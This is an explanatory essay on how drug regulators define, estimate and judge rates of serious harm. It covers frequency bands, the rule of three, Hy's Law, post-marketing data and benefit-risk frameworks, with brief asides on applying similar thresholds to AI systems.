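# Rate thresholds for serious harm: why 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 can be unacceptable for a drug, and whether AI systems could be held to similar limits

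## What the rates from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 mean

Any medicine can harm some of the people who take it. Drug regulators, the public bodies that decide which medicines companies may sell, therefore want to know the rate at which a drug causes serious harm. They have often refused, restricted or withdrawn drugs that seriously harmed between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 patients, but they have left others with similar or higher rates on the market. A rate threshold would replace some of this case-by-case judgement with a set number, above which a defined action, such as withdrawal, would follow. One could imagine similar thresholds for AI systems, which can also reach very large numbers of people.

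Drug regulators' guidance sets no general limit on how often a medicine may cause serious harm. The European Commission's 2009 guideline on the summary of product characteristics (the official description of a medicine, written for health professionals) gives detailed instructions for sorting harms by frequency, but no frequency at which a medicine becomes unacceptable. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighs risks against benefits. *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies for US Drug Development*, a handbook from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, quotes the agency's definition of a safe product as one with "acceptable risks, given the magnitude of the benefit expected", for a specific population and considering the alternatives. That definition is hard to reconcile with a single limit, because the tolerable rate depends on the benefit, and a rate of 1 in 1,000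 may be too high for a headache tablet but acceptable for a cancer drug.

The range still matters because clinical trials seldom enrol enough people to reveal harms much rarer than 1 in 10,000. Also, for many ordinary drugs, whose benefit to each user is modest, serious harm probably starts to outweigh benefit at a rate somewhere in this range.

### Events, reactions and the word "serious"

An adverse event is any untoward medical occurrence in a patient exposed to a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. Someone who starts a new blood-pressure tablet and breaks a leg a week later has had an adverse event, even if they fell because the pavement was icy. The term "adverse reaction" is narrower and means a harmful and unintended response for which a causal link to the medicine is at least a reasonable possibility. These definitions come from the International Council for Harmonisation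 (ICH), through which regulators in Europe, the United States, Japan and elsewhere agree on common rules. The current European version, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), took effect in March 2026, and the FDA has issued its own final version, *E2D(R1) Post-Approval Safety Data*.

The distinction between the two terms is less clear in practice. If a doctor or patient reports an event spontaneously, the European Medicines Agency treats it as an adverse reaction for reporting purposes, even when the reporter offers no view on the cause. The broken leg can therefore enter a database of suspected reactions. Counts from such a database include only suspected reactions, so turning them into a rate of harm takes further work.

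"Serious" has a fixed meaning too. An adverse event or reaction is serious if the patient dies, is in danger of dying at the time, has to enter hospital or stay there longer, or is left with a lasting or significant disability, or if a child has a birth defect. An event that might have killed the patient had it been more severe does not count as life-threatening. The ICH definition also includes "important medical events", a category that leaves room for clinical judgement. It covers events that put the patient in jeopardy or require treatment to prevent one of the other outcomes. Seizures that do not lead to a hospital admission, intensive treatment at home for an allergic spasm of the airways, and the development of drug dependence can all qualify.

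In drug safety, "severe" describes how intense an event is, while "serious" describes its outcome or the action it calls for. FDA's *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995), the American edition of an earlier ICH text, gives the example of a severe headache, which may be of minor medical importance. A heart attack can be mild but still serious, because it normally puts the patient in hospital. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Health Journalism Glossary* gives a fever of 102 to 104°F that keeps someone off work as an example of grade 3, or severe, on the scale researchers use for intensity. Such a fever need not send anyone to hospital.

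"Serious" is too broad a category to base a threshold on by itself. The FDA text uses the term to decide which cases a company must report quickly, and a broad definition is sensible for that purpose. But one extra night in hospital and a death each count as one serious event, so two drugs that both cause serious reactions in 1 patient in 2,000 may do very different amounts of harm. A limit on "serious harm" has to name the harm, or weight the different outcomes, before its number means much.

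### What goes into a rate

An event rate is the number of events divided by a denominator. For a drug, the denominator may be patients treated or person-years (one person-year is one person taking the drug for one year). For a software product, it might be users or conversations. The choice of denominator changes the rate a great deal, so nobody can check a figure like "1 in 1,000" unless it comes with a denominator and a time period.

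Suppose a reaction to a drug occurs at a constant rate of 2 cases per 1,000 person-years. A patient's risk of having had the reaction after *t* years of treatment is then 1 − e^(−0.002*t*). For the same drug, that risk is about 1 in 26,000 after one week, 1 in 2,000 after three months, 1 in 500 after a year and 1 in 50 after ten years. The European Commission asks companies that hold data per person-year to convert them into the proportion of patients affected over the most representative period of exposure, which might be a week, three months or a year. It warns that this may mislead where the hazard grows with time, in which case the company should describe the pattern in words.

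A rate also needs a comparison, because people have heart attacks, seizures and liver disease without taking the drug. The rate at which they do so is called the background rate. It should come from otherwise comparable people, such as trial patients who received a placebo (a dummy treatment). Excess risk is the event rate among people who took the drug minus the background rate, and it is the best available estimate of how much risk the drug adds.

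In an invented trial, 8 of every 1,000 patients on a drug have a heart attack within a year, against 6 of every 1,000 on placebo. The event rate on the drug is 8 in 1,000, and the excess risk is 2 in 1,000, or 1 in 500. The relative risk, which is the first rate divided by the second, is 1.33, so a newspaper could fairly report that the drug raises the risk of a heart attack by a third. If the two rates were 8 and 6 in 100,000, the relative risk would still be 1.33, but the excess risk would be only 1 in 50,000. Relative risk can be useful evidence that a drug has an effect, but it cannot show how many people the drug harms. The European Commission tells companies not to present relative risks from clinical studies without the absolute figures.

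Under a threshold based on the event rate, all 8 heart attacks per 1,000 users of the first drug would count as caused by the drug, even though 6 would have happened anyway. Excess risk is the better measure for judging whether a drug is worth its harms.

### The five frequency bands

The vocabulary that regulators use for these rates goes back to the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which the World Health Organization and UNESCO founded in 1949 (Blackburn, Heaton and colleagues, *CIOMS Cumulative Glossary with a Focus on Pharmacovigilance*, 2025). Its third working group on drug safety, with members from regulators and drug companies, met from 1992 to 1994. The group found that companies described the same medicines differently from one country to the next, and that "rare" and "frequent" had no agreed meaning. Its 1995 report proposed a standard scale,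 which the second edition, CIOMS's *Guidelines for Preparing Core Clinical-Safety Information on Drugs* (1999), reprints. The figures in the last column below are calculated from the bands.

| Band | Share of patients affected | In per cent | Cases per million patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | at least 1 in 10 | 10% or more | 100,000 or more |
| Common | at least 1 in 100, below 1 in 10 | 1% to below 10% | 10,000 to below 100,000 |
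| Uncommon | at least 1 in 1,000, below 1 in 100 | 0.1% to below 1% | 1,000 to below 10,000 |
| Rare | at least 1 in 10,000, below 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% to below 0.1% | 100 to below 1,000 |
| Very rare | below 1 in 10,000 | below 0.01% | below 100 |

The range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 therefore covers "uncommon" and "rare" reactions, except that a rate of exactly 1 in 100 counts as common. The reaction with 2 cases per 1,000 person-years would be very rare for patients on the one-week course, rare after three months, uncommon after a year and common after ten years.

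CIOMS made the outermost bands optional. European product information uses all five, plus "not known" for reactions whose frequency cannot be estimated from the available data. The European Commission asks for one table of adverse reactions, arranged by the part of the body affected, then by frequency, then by seriousness. Companies may not add general reassurances such as "well tolerated". *Adverse Drug Reactions in Summaries of Product Characteristics and Patient Information Leaflets*, from the Croatian regulator HALMED, recommends giving patients the same information in plain wording, such as 1 out of 100 patients taking the medicine.

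The bands describe how often a reaction happens, not whether that rate is acceptable. The clearest evidence is a sample sentence that the European Commission gives companies as a model for summarizing a drug's safety. After mentioning headache and dizziness, the Commission writes that serious acute liver injury and agranulocytosis (a dangerous loss of white blood cells) may occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. The sample is for a medicine on the market, and the Commission describes both of these grave reactions as rare.

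CIOMS uses "threshold" to mean the strength of evidence at which a company should add a suspected reaction to its safety information, not a limit on harm. The working group ranked 39 criteria for that decision, such as whether the reaction returns when the patient takes the drug again, but declined to set an exact threshold. It advised acting on weaker evidence when the reaction is serious, when good alternative drugs exist, when the condition is trivial, or when the drug is preventive or widely used. It also said that very serious reactions, even at rates below 1 in 10,000, may be reason to reconsider whether a medicine should be sold without a prescription, or to limit the pack size.

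The frequency band for a reaction in European product information is only a rough guide to how often the drug causes it, because the European Commission wants companies to choose the band from the crude event rate, without subtracting the rate on placebo. In a specimen table from CIOMS, 6.5% of patients on an imaginary drug have diarrhoea, against 4.9% on placebo, and nausea is less frequent on the drug (2.7%) than on placebo (3.7%). Going by the crude rates, both would count as common if the company judged them to be reactions at all. For a serious reaction that also occurs on placebo, such as suicide (the Commission's example), the company can state both rates, but the crude rate still determines the band.

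Two other rules also tend to put a reaction in a more frequent band. When sources point to different bands, the company should normally use the most frequent one. If nobody saw a reaction in the trials but doctors reported it later, its band is based on the upper confidence bound, the highest rate that the trials cannot exclude. With no cases among 3,600 patients, that bound is 1 in 1,200, so under the European Commission's rules the company would list the reaction as "rare". With no cases among 2,900 patients, it would be "uncommon". The true rate might be far lower in both examples.

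The bands can also understate how often a harm occurs, because a trial can miss cases or enrol healthier patients than those who later take the drug. CIOMS accepted that estimates for anything less frequent than "common" would be imprecise, because they have to rest on very large studies or on spontaneous reports. This includes the whole range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The European Commission has since barred companies from assigning a band from spontaneous reporting rates.

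### The same rate in different numbers of people

The number of people injured depends on both the rate of harm and the number of users. If a harm affects 1 in 10,000 users, the expected number of cases is 0.1 among 1,000 users, 100 among a million and 10,000 among 100 million. An expected number of 0.1 means that about nine in ten groups of 1,000 users would have no cases. If a harm affects 1 in 100 users, the expected number is 10 among 1,000 users, 10,000 among a million and a million among 100 million.

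Each user faces the same risk in all of these groups, so it isn't obvious that the larger totals should change the judgement. If the drug's total benefit also grows in proportion to the number of users, the balance between benefit and injury stays the same. But there are other reasons to be more cautious when more people take a drug. A mistaken estimate does more damage when 100 million people rely on it, and a study or warning that costs the same regardless of the number of users can prevent far more harm when there are many. Wide use also tends to bring in people with milder complaints, who have less to gain.

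Often nothing about an individual patient shows whether a drug caused their illness. If the illness already strikes 1 person in 10,000 over the same period, and the drug adds another 1 in 10,000, a million users will have about 200 cases, half of which would have occurred without the drug.

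## How the rate of a serious drug harm is estimated

A serious reaction is easiest to count when it almost never occurs without the drug, because there is almost no background rate to subtract. Even so, a company that has tested a new drug on a few thousand people will often have seen no cases. The true rate could still be well above zero, and how high it could plausibly be depends mainly on the size of the trial.

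### When no patient has the reaction

Suppose that every patient has the same probability *p* of a reaction, and that one patient's outcome has no bearing on another's. Each patient escapes the reaction with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* patients escape it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

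Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If none of n patients has the reaction, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no reactions in 3,000 patients, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 patients with no reactions. The approximation is poor for very small groups, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who combine studies, recommends it only for samples above 30. The 3 is specific to 95% confidence, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* offers a formula for other levels. At 99% the 3 becomes 4.6, and the bound for the same 3,000 patients rises to about 1 in 650. If one of the 3,000 does have the reaction, the 95% bound rises to about 1 in 630.

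If the true rate is exactly at the bound, the probability of seeing no cases is 5%. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies below the bound, although Beasley and Tamura describe it that way in *What We Know and Do Not Know by Conventional Statistical Standards*. The probability that the rate is high also depends on what doctors knew beforehand, such as whether closely related drugs cause the same reaction.

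Developers can also use the rule to plan a trial. According to the FDA's 2009 guidance *Drug-Induced Liver Injury*, a reaction that affects 1 in *n* patients has at least a 95% chance of appearing among 3*n* patients, if investigators observe them well. In a trial of 3,000 patients, a reaction with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing at all.

When investigators report zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly they looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. If they would have caught only half of the cases, 3,000 patients count as 1,500, and the upper bound on the rate doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. The same applies to any series of trials without a failure, including tests of an AI system.

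### How many people take a drug before approval

Since 1995, regulators have shared a guideline on how many people should take a new drug before approval if it is meant for long-term treatment of a non-life-threatening condition. In the European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), usually called ICH E1, the expected total is about 1,500 people, of whom 300 to 600 should take the drug for six months and 100 for at least a year. The American edition is the FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995). For drugs in general, the FDA says a typical application includes 1,000 to 3,000 subjects.

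In *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (2013), Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues counted how many people had taken each of 200 new medicines before the European Union approved it between 2000 and 2010. The median was 1,708 people for standard medicines and 438 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. The bounds in the table below come from the rule of three and assume that nobody had the reaction.

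| Group | People who took the drug | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| ICH E1, treated for a year | 100 | 1 in 33 |
| ICH E1, treated for six months | 300 to 600 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 |
| ICH E1, in total | 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
| EU orphan medicines, median | 438 | about 1 in 150 |
| EU standard medicines, median | 1,708 | about 1 in 570 |
| Typical US application | 1,000 to 3,000 | 1 in 330 to 1 in 1,000 |

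These programmes can therefore provide some information about harms in the upper part of the range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and almost none about those in the lower part. The European Medicines Agency does not expect developers to characterize events that occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. It does expect them to study more patients in some circumstances, such as when a similar drug has already caused a specific serious reaction, when the benefit is small, or when only a few of the people treated benefit, as with a preventive drug for healthy people.

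If anything, the European medians overstate how many people were tested for slow reactions. Duijnhoven and colleagues counted everyone who had taken at least one dose, including healthy volunteers, and many of these people cannot have taken the drug long enough to develop one. Only 25 of the 84 medicines for chronic use had more than 1,000 patients with a year of treatment. The researchers would like regulators to ask for 1,000 to 1,500 long-term patients, but they concede that patients and doctors would not accept the delay of a much larger programme. Even if 1,500 patients were followed for a year without a case, the upper bound on the rate would be 1 in 500.

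### How a background rate raises the number needed

When a harm has a background rate, investigators have to compare two groups and judge whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 patients on placebo has a heart attack during the trial and that the drug doubles this to 2 in 1,000. The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

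where *p*₁ is the background rate and *p*₂ the rate on the drug. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. Here the calculation is 7.85 × 0.002995 / 0.000001, or about 23,500 patients in each group and 47,000 in all. Duijnhoven and colleagues give 23,511 for this case and 117,697 for a background rate of 1 in 5,000. At a background rate of 1 in 10,000, the formula gives about 235,000.

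The reason is the small number of events. With 23,500 patients in each group, we would expect about 24 heart attacks on placebo and 47 on the drug, a gap that chance would seldom produce. With 3,000 in each group, we would expect about 3 and 6, a gap that chance could easily produce.

A high background rate also makes a fixed excess risk harder to detect. In each row below, the drug harms 1 extra patient in 1,000. The first and last figures come from Beasley and Tamura, and the middle one comes from Duijnhoven and colleagues. Their statistical methods differ slightly, but all three figures are for an 80% chance of detecting the harm.

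| Rate without the drug | Rate with the drug | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| practically zero | 1 in 1,000 | 7,905 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 23,511 |
| 5 in 1,000 | 6 in 1,000 | 87,851 |

For the same reason, a handful of cases can be strong evidence when the background rate is tiny. Beasley and Tamura cite figures showing that Stevens-Johnson syndrome and toxic epidermal necrolysis, two forms of a reaction in which the skin dies and peels away, together affect about 6.5 people per million a year. Among 3,000 patients followed for a year, the probability of two or more cases by chance is about 1 in 5,000, whereas two extra heart attacks could easily occur by chance because heart attacks are much more common.

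The diabetes drug rosiglitazone shows how hard it is to tell whether a drug adds cases of a common illness. In trials that the cardiologist Steven Nissen and his colleague Kathy Wolski pooled in 2007, about 36 in 10,000 patients in the comparison groups had a heart attack, and the drug seemed to raise the odds by 43%. Duijnhoven and colleagues calculate that a single trial would have needed about 30,000 patients in each group to detect such an effect. Pooling smaller trials was more practical, but for rare events the result can depend on the method. Beasley and Tamura object that Nissen and Wolski's method had to discard every trial without an event, which for heart attacks was 10 of the 48. A later reanalysis that kept all 48 trials estimated 1.8 extra heart attacks per 1,000 patients, with a 95% interval from 0.8 fewer to 3.8 more. The interval includes both no excess and an excess of about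 1 in 260.

Pooling trials can also create an apparent effect where there is none. Ball, Kurek and colleagues warn in *Global Regulatory Landscape for Aggregate Safety Assessments* against adding up trials without allowing for the differences between them. For example, in one hypothetical trial, 2,000 older patients take a drug, 500 take placebo, and 1% of each group has a stroke. In a second, 500 younger patients take the drug, 2,000 take placebo, and 0.2% of each group has a stroke. The drug has no effect in either trial, but adding the numbers gives 21 strokes among 2,500 patients on the drug and 9 among 2,500 on placebo, because the combined drug group has more older patients.

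Showing that a drug does *not* cause a common illness takes even more patients. A trial with no clear difference between its groups may have been too small to detect one. Beasley and Tamura calculate that ruling out a 30% increase over a background rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 228,000 patients in each group.

### Using milder injuries to predict rare ones

Investigators can partly work around these numbers for liver damage. The FDA defines severe drug-induced liver injury as irreversible liver failure that kills the patient or requires a transplant. Most drugs withdrawn for liver damage caused severe injury in no more than about 1 in 10,000 users, so trials seldom include a case. But the same drugs cause milder injury much more often, and blood tests can detect it.

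Injured liver cells leak enzymes called aminotransferases into the blood. A raised level alone is a poor warning, because many drugs raise it harmlessly. Tacrine, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, raised it in as many as half of patients without causing severe injury. A simultaneous rise in bilirubin, a yellow waste pigment, is more worrying. The liver has so much spare capacity for clearing bilirubin that the level rises only when the damage is extensive. The liver specialist Hyman Zimmerman observed that, before transplants were available, 10% to 50% of patients with both drug-induced liver-cell injury and jaundice died.

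FDA staff turned his observation into a test for new drugs, informally known as Hy's Law. Its three components are:

1. More patients on the drug than on placebo, or on a comparison drug that is harmless to the liver, have aminotransferase levels at least three times the upper limit of normal.
2. At least one of these patients also has bilirubin above twice the upper limit of normal, without early signs of blocked bile flow.
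3. Nothing else explains the combination, such as viral hepatitis, existing liver disease or another drug.

The FDA estimates that severe liver injury occurs at roughly one tenth the rate of Hy's Law cases, although elsewhere in the same guidance it says "at least" one tenth. The estimate is consistent with large studies in Spain and Sweden, where about 10% of patients with drug-induced liver injury and raised bilirubin or jaundice died or needed a transplant.

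Combining the rule of three with the ratio lets a trial put a bound on the rate of severe injury that is ten times lower. If none of 3,000 well-observed patients is a Hy's Law case, the rate of such cases is probably below 1 in 1,000, and the rate of severe injury below 1 in 10,000. A trial that counted only liver failures would need 30,000 patients to reach the same bound. However, the bound is only as reliable as the ratio. If one in five Hy's Law cases went on to liver failure with a particular drug, the bound would be 1 in 5,000.

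The beta blocker dilevalol is the standard example. In its clinical trials, two patients out of about 1,000 were Hy's Law cases, a rate of 1 in 500, which implies severe injury in about 1 in 5,000. The United States did not approve the drug, and a study in Portugal, where it was on sale, later revealed fatal liver injury. The trials gave good evidence that dilevalol could cause severe liver injury, but the estimate of 1 in 5,000 is very rough because it rests on two people. A 95% interval for two cases in 1,000 runs from about 1 in 4,100 to 1 in 140, so even if the one-tenth ratio were exact, the rate of severe injury could be anywhere from 1 in 41,000 to 1 in 1,400.

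Tasosartan, another blood-pressure drug, had a single Hy's Law case. The FDA, which regards one case as worrisome and two as highly predictive, asked for a much larger trial database, but the developer abandoned the drug instead.

Predictions can be compared with outcomes for a few drugs. Two of 1,195 trial patients on the painkiller bromfenac had the warning combination, and from this the FDA derives a predicted rate of severe injury between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 with long-term use. After approval, the estimated rate was about 1 in 10,000. In trials of ximelagatran, an anticoagulant, 37 of about 7,000 patients had raised enzymes and raised bilirubin, but so did 5 of 6,230 patients on the comparison treatment. Only 13 of the 37 clearly had no other explanation. Counting those 13 gives a Hy's Law rate of about 1 in 500 and a predicted rate of severe injury of about 1 in 5,000. Counting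 all 37 would nearly triple both rates. At least one of the 7,000 died of liver damage, which is consistent with the lower prediction but not enough to confirm it.

The FDA said in 2009 that it knew of no drug with Hy's Law cases that had later proved harmless to the liver in wider use. That record is impressive, but it is partly a result of caution, because once a developer drops a drug like tasosartan, nobody finds out whether it would have harmed the liver in wider use.

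The ratio may also vary from drug to drug. *Androgenic anabolic steroid-induced liver injury* reviews published cases of liver injury from bodybuilding steroids. Of the 34 patients with enough data, 17 met the Hy's Law criteria, and none died or needed a transplant. This does not rule out the one-tenth estimate, because if each of the 17 had a 10% risk of death or transplant, there would be a 17% chance that all of them avoided both. As *Biomarkers in DILI* notes, most patients who meet the criteria recover fully, so the test is better at identifying dangerous drugs than at predicting which patients will die.

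Care within trials could shift the ratio in the opposite direction. The FDA recommends blood tests every two to four weeks in early trials, and investigators stop the drug when the results look dangerous, so some patients recover who would have developed liver failure in ordinary practice. If doctors test less often once the drug is on sale, severe injury may be more frequent than estimated from the trials.

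### Reports and databases after approval

Once a drug is on sale, far more people take it, and reactions too rare to show up in trials begin to appear. For decades, spontaneous reports have been the main source of information on these reactions. Many cases go unreported, so the number of reports understates the number of cases by an unknown amount. The number of people treated is also not known exactly, as Beasley and Tamura point out, although it can be estimated from sales or prescriptions.

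The estimated rate depends heavily on what share of cases doctors report and how many people took the drug. In an invented example, a regulator has 40 reports of liver failure for a drug that somewhere between 400,000 and 800,000 people have taken. If doctors report half of all cases and there were 800,000 users, the true rate is 1 in 10,000. If they report one case in twenty and there were 400,000 users, it is 1 in 500. Some of the cases may also have had nothing to do with the drug.

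The share of cases that doctors report also changes over time and from drug to drug. *Data-driven identification of structural alerts*, a study of chemical features linked to liver injury, notes that doctors may over-report reactions to a new or distrusted drug and under-report those to a trusted one. A rise in reports after a newspaper story may therefore be weak evidence about the drug. Duijnhoven and colleagues observe that reporting also depends on somebody suspecting the drug. People can suspect a drug when an illness is rare and striking, but they are much less likely to when a disease is common and takes years to develop. For example, a doctor whose 70-year-old patient has a heart attack has no particular reason to suspect a drug.

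Reports are therefore better for raising a suspicion than for measuring a rate. To measure a rate, researchers use cohort studies, which follow a defined group of users and usually a comparison group. The researchers may recruit the patients themselves or find them in databases of medical records and insurance claims. Either way, they know how many people in the study took the drug.

One such study, *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, followed emergency department patients given methoxyflurane, an inhaled painkiller. Its target was 1,250 patients. If none of them had a liver problem, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1 in 417. But the researchers expected 16 liver events in the group anyway, so the rule was unlikely to be useful. They added a comparison group of similar size from the same period, and another from a different period to increase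 statistical power.

A large database can reduce the role of chance to almost nothing, but a drug's users may still differ from non-users, because doctors choose drugs for a reason. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives the example of COX-2 inhibitors, painkillers that doctors tend to prescribe to people already at risk of stomach bleeding. Suppose that 40% of a drug's users have a history that triples the risk of a bleed, against 20% of the comparison group. The users will have a 29% higher rate of bleeds even if the drug causes none, and adding a million patients will not change that. Researchers can adjust for the history if the records contain it. A hidden difference of this kind is unlikely to explain a tenfold increase, but it could very plausibly explain an excess of 1 in 1,000 on a background rate of 5 in 1,000,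 a 20% increase.

Hammad and colleagues explain that random errors in the records, if equally common in both groups, usually make a harm look smaller than it is. If a drug raises the rate of liver injury from 1 to 2 in 1,000 and the database misses half of all cases, the excess risk appears to be 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, although the relative risk is still 2. If the database instead wrongly adds 1 case per 1,000 people in each group, the rates become 2 and 3 in 1,000, so the excess risk is right but the relative risk falls to 1.5.

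### Person-time and the assumption of constant risk

In ordinary use, some patients take a drug for a week and others for ten years, so researchers often add up everyone's time on the drug and give the rate per person-year. The blogger Cremieux explains that the rule of three also applies to these rates: if nobody has the event in *N* person-years, the upper bound is about 3/*N* per year, which is tiny when *N* is in the millions. But almost every ordinary illness will occur among millions of people, so this bound is only useful for harms that almost never occur without the drug. It also assumes that somebody would have recorded any cases.

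A single rate per person-year describes each user's risk well only if the risk stays constant throughout treatment. If 3,000 patients each take a drug for a month and 250 others each take it for a year, both groups contribute 250 person-years. If neither group has a case, both give an upper bound of 12 per 1,000 person-years. But the larger group provides much more evidence about an allergic reaction that occurs within days, and none about damage that takes six months to appear. One of Cremieux's readers makes the same objection with cigarettes: 1,000 people who smoke for one year and 50 who smoke for twenty have the same number of person-years, but the long-term smokers will have much more disease.

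Averaging can also hide an early risk. If a reaction affects 1 in 1,000 people in their first three months and never afterwards, and the average user takes the drug for five years, the overall rate is about 1 in 5,000 per person-year. A new user's risk over the first three months is 1 in 1,000, five times the average risk for a whole year.

Calculating separate rates for different periods of treatment avoids this problem, but each rate is then based on fewer cases. The FDA suggests that companies report liver events both per patient and per person-year, and describe separately the patients who took the drug long enough to be at risk, for example at least a month. In short trials of ximelagatran after joint replacement, for example, patients on the drug had raised liver enzymes no more often than patients on the comparison treatment. But in trials longer than 35 days, 7.6% of patients on ximelagatran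 had enzyme levels above three times the upper limit of normal, compared with 1.1% of patients on warfarin. The rise typically began one to six months after the first dose.

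## How regulators decide that a rate is unacceptable

Suppose that a drug causes fatal liver failure in 1 of every 3,000 patients per year of treatment. Neither American nor European law specifies whether that rate is too high, so even with a precise estimate, the regulator has to weigh the drug's harms against its benefits.

### The legal tests

A company needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a new drug in the United States. Under section 505 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the agency can approve a drug only if it is safe and effective for the uses described in its labeling. The original 1938 Act required only that a drug be safe. Congress added the effectiveness requirement in 1962, and since then, as the Supreme Court explained, the FDA has had to refuse or withdraw approval for any drug that lacks "substantial evidence" that it works.

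Under the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), a company shows that a drug is safe by showing that its benefits outweigh its risks. In 2012 Congress told the FDA to make this comparison within a structured framework, but did not change the criteria for approval. The economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) point out in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* that Congress named some relevant factors, such as the seriousness of the disease, but did not say how to balance benefits against risks.

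Under section 505(e) of the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938), as published by the Social Security Administration, the government must withdraw a drug's approval, after offering the company a hearing, if evidence shows that the drug is unsafe under its approved conditions of use. It must also do so if new evidence, taken together with the old, means that the drug is "not shown to be safe". That phrase puts much of the burden of proof on the company, since the FDA can act without proof that the drug does more harm than good. If there is an imminent hazard to public health, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend approval at once and hold the hearing afterwards.

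In the European Union, the equivalent rule is Article 116 of Directive 2001/83/EC. Authorities must suspend, revoke or vary a medicine's marketing authorisation (its licence for sale) if they consider that the medicine is harmful, lacks therapeutic efficacy, has an unfavourable risk-benefit balance, or does not have its declared composition. They can vary a licence to keep a drug on sale for fewer patients or under stricter conditions. The balance also matters for new medicines. The European Parliament (2024), in its position on a reform of the law, called it a fundamental principle that only medicines with a positive benefit-risk balance receive authorisation.

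The EU completed that reform in November 2026. *EU Pharma Package Approved* (2026), a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, says a new directive will replace Directive 2001/83/EC. Most of the new rules apply only from December 2028, according to Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica, que se aplicará en su mayoría*.

### The FDA's framework

FDA reviewers set out their reasoning in a table with one row each for the condition, the current treatments, the drug's benefit, and its risks and how to manage them. In each row, they record the evidence and its uncertainties separately from their conclusions. They then write an overall conclusion. The right-hand column below shows how they might assess a hypothetical drug for preventing migraine.

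| Row | What the FDA considers | The invented migraine drug |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | How serious it is and how it affects patients' lives | Disabling attacks, but rarely a threat to life |
| Current treatments | How well they work, how safe they are, and whom they fail | One established drug with no known fatal reactions, which does not help everyone |
| Benefit | The size of the effect, how long it lasts, and how much it matters to patients | 24 fewer days of migraine a year, against 18 with the established drug |
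| Risk and risk management | How severe, frequent and reversible the harms are, and whether doctors can predict or prevent them | Fatal liver failure in 1 in 3,000 patients a year, perhaps preventable with regular blood tests |

The FDA accepts greater risks when a disease is serious and patients have no good treatment. It accepts less risk when safer treatments exist, or when a drug is preventive and its users may be healthy. The maker of the migraine drug would therefore need to show that the drug offers something the established one does not, such as working in patients whom the established drug fails. The FDA also views a drug more favourably if patients can tell early on whether it is helping. Someone who stops the migraine drug after three months because it has not worked avoids three quarters of the first year's risk, provided the risk is constant.

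To manage a risk, the FDA can add warnings to the labeling, exclude some patients from the approved use, or require a special safety programme. If a measure relies on blood tests that the trials did not include, or that ordinary clinics would struggle to carry out, the FDA counts its effectiveness as a further uncertainty.

How much uncertainty the agency accepts also depends on the disease. For a rare and serious illness, it may have to rely on trials of about 400 patients, which cannot rule out a death rate of 1 in 150. The agency might tolerate that uncertainty if the disease is otherwise fatal, but for a migraine drug it would have a strong reason to ask for more data.

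The FDA calls the final assessment a "qualitative, subjective judgment". A written explanation of the reasoning is often enough. Companies may submit calculations that combine benefits and risks, but the results do not determine the decision. Two reviewers could therefore agree on every entry in the table and still disagree about whether to approve the drug.

### What CIOMS added in 2025

CIOMS, the international body that standardized the frequency bands, has also written guidance on this judgement. *Benefit-risk balance for medicinal products* (2025) is the consensus report of its twelfth working group, which included more than forty people from regulators, companies and universities. It replaces a 1998 report that dealt mainly with drugs already on the market. The new report covers a drug's whole life, and the group wants companies to design their trials around the benefit-risk question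 from the start.

The group recommends a structured framework much like the FDA's for every assessment, supplemented by calculations in complex cases. It suggests a diagram called a value tree, which shows the few benefits and risks that matter most. One method it discusses is multi-criteria decision analysis, in which assessors score each drug on each outcome, multiply the scores by weights for importance, and add up the results. The European Medicines Agency has suggested this method for cases where decision makers disagree, because the numbers may help them see what they disagree about.

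CIOMS also wants assessors to state their value judgements explicitly and to involve patients throughout, including in choosing which benefits and risks to treat as central. It considers this especially important now that so many drugs reach the market with large gaps in the evidence. It estimates that special situations, such as accelerated approval and rare diseases, may account for up to half of recently approved drugs and vaccines.

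These practices make a decision easier to check, but somebody still has to decide how to weigh a rare death against modest relief for thousands of people.

### The break-even rate

The FDA does not prescribe a particular calculation, but a simple one shows what a decision implies. It requires a common unit for benefits and harms, and health economists often use the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health. A year at 60% of full health counts as 0.6 QALYs.

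Let *b* be the average benefit per patient after subtracting minor side effects, *h* the loss from one serious reaction, and *r* the excess risk of that reaction. The average patient's net gain is then

*b* − *r* × *h*

which is zero when *r* = *b*/*h*. This is the break-even rate. Above it, the drug does more harm than good on average.

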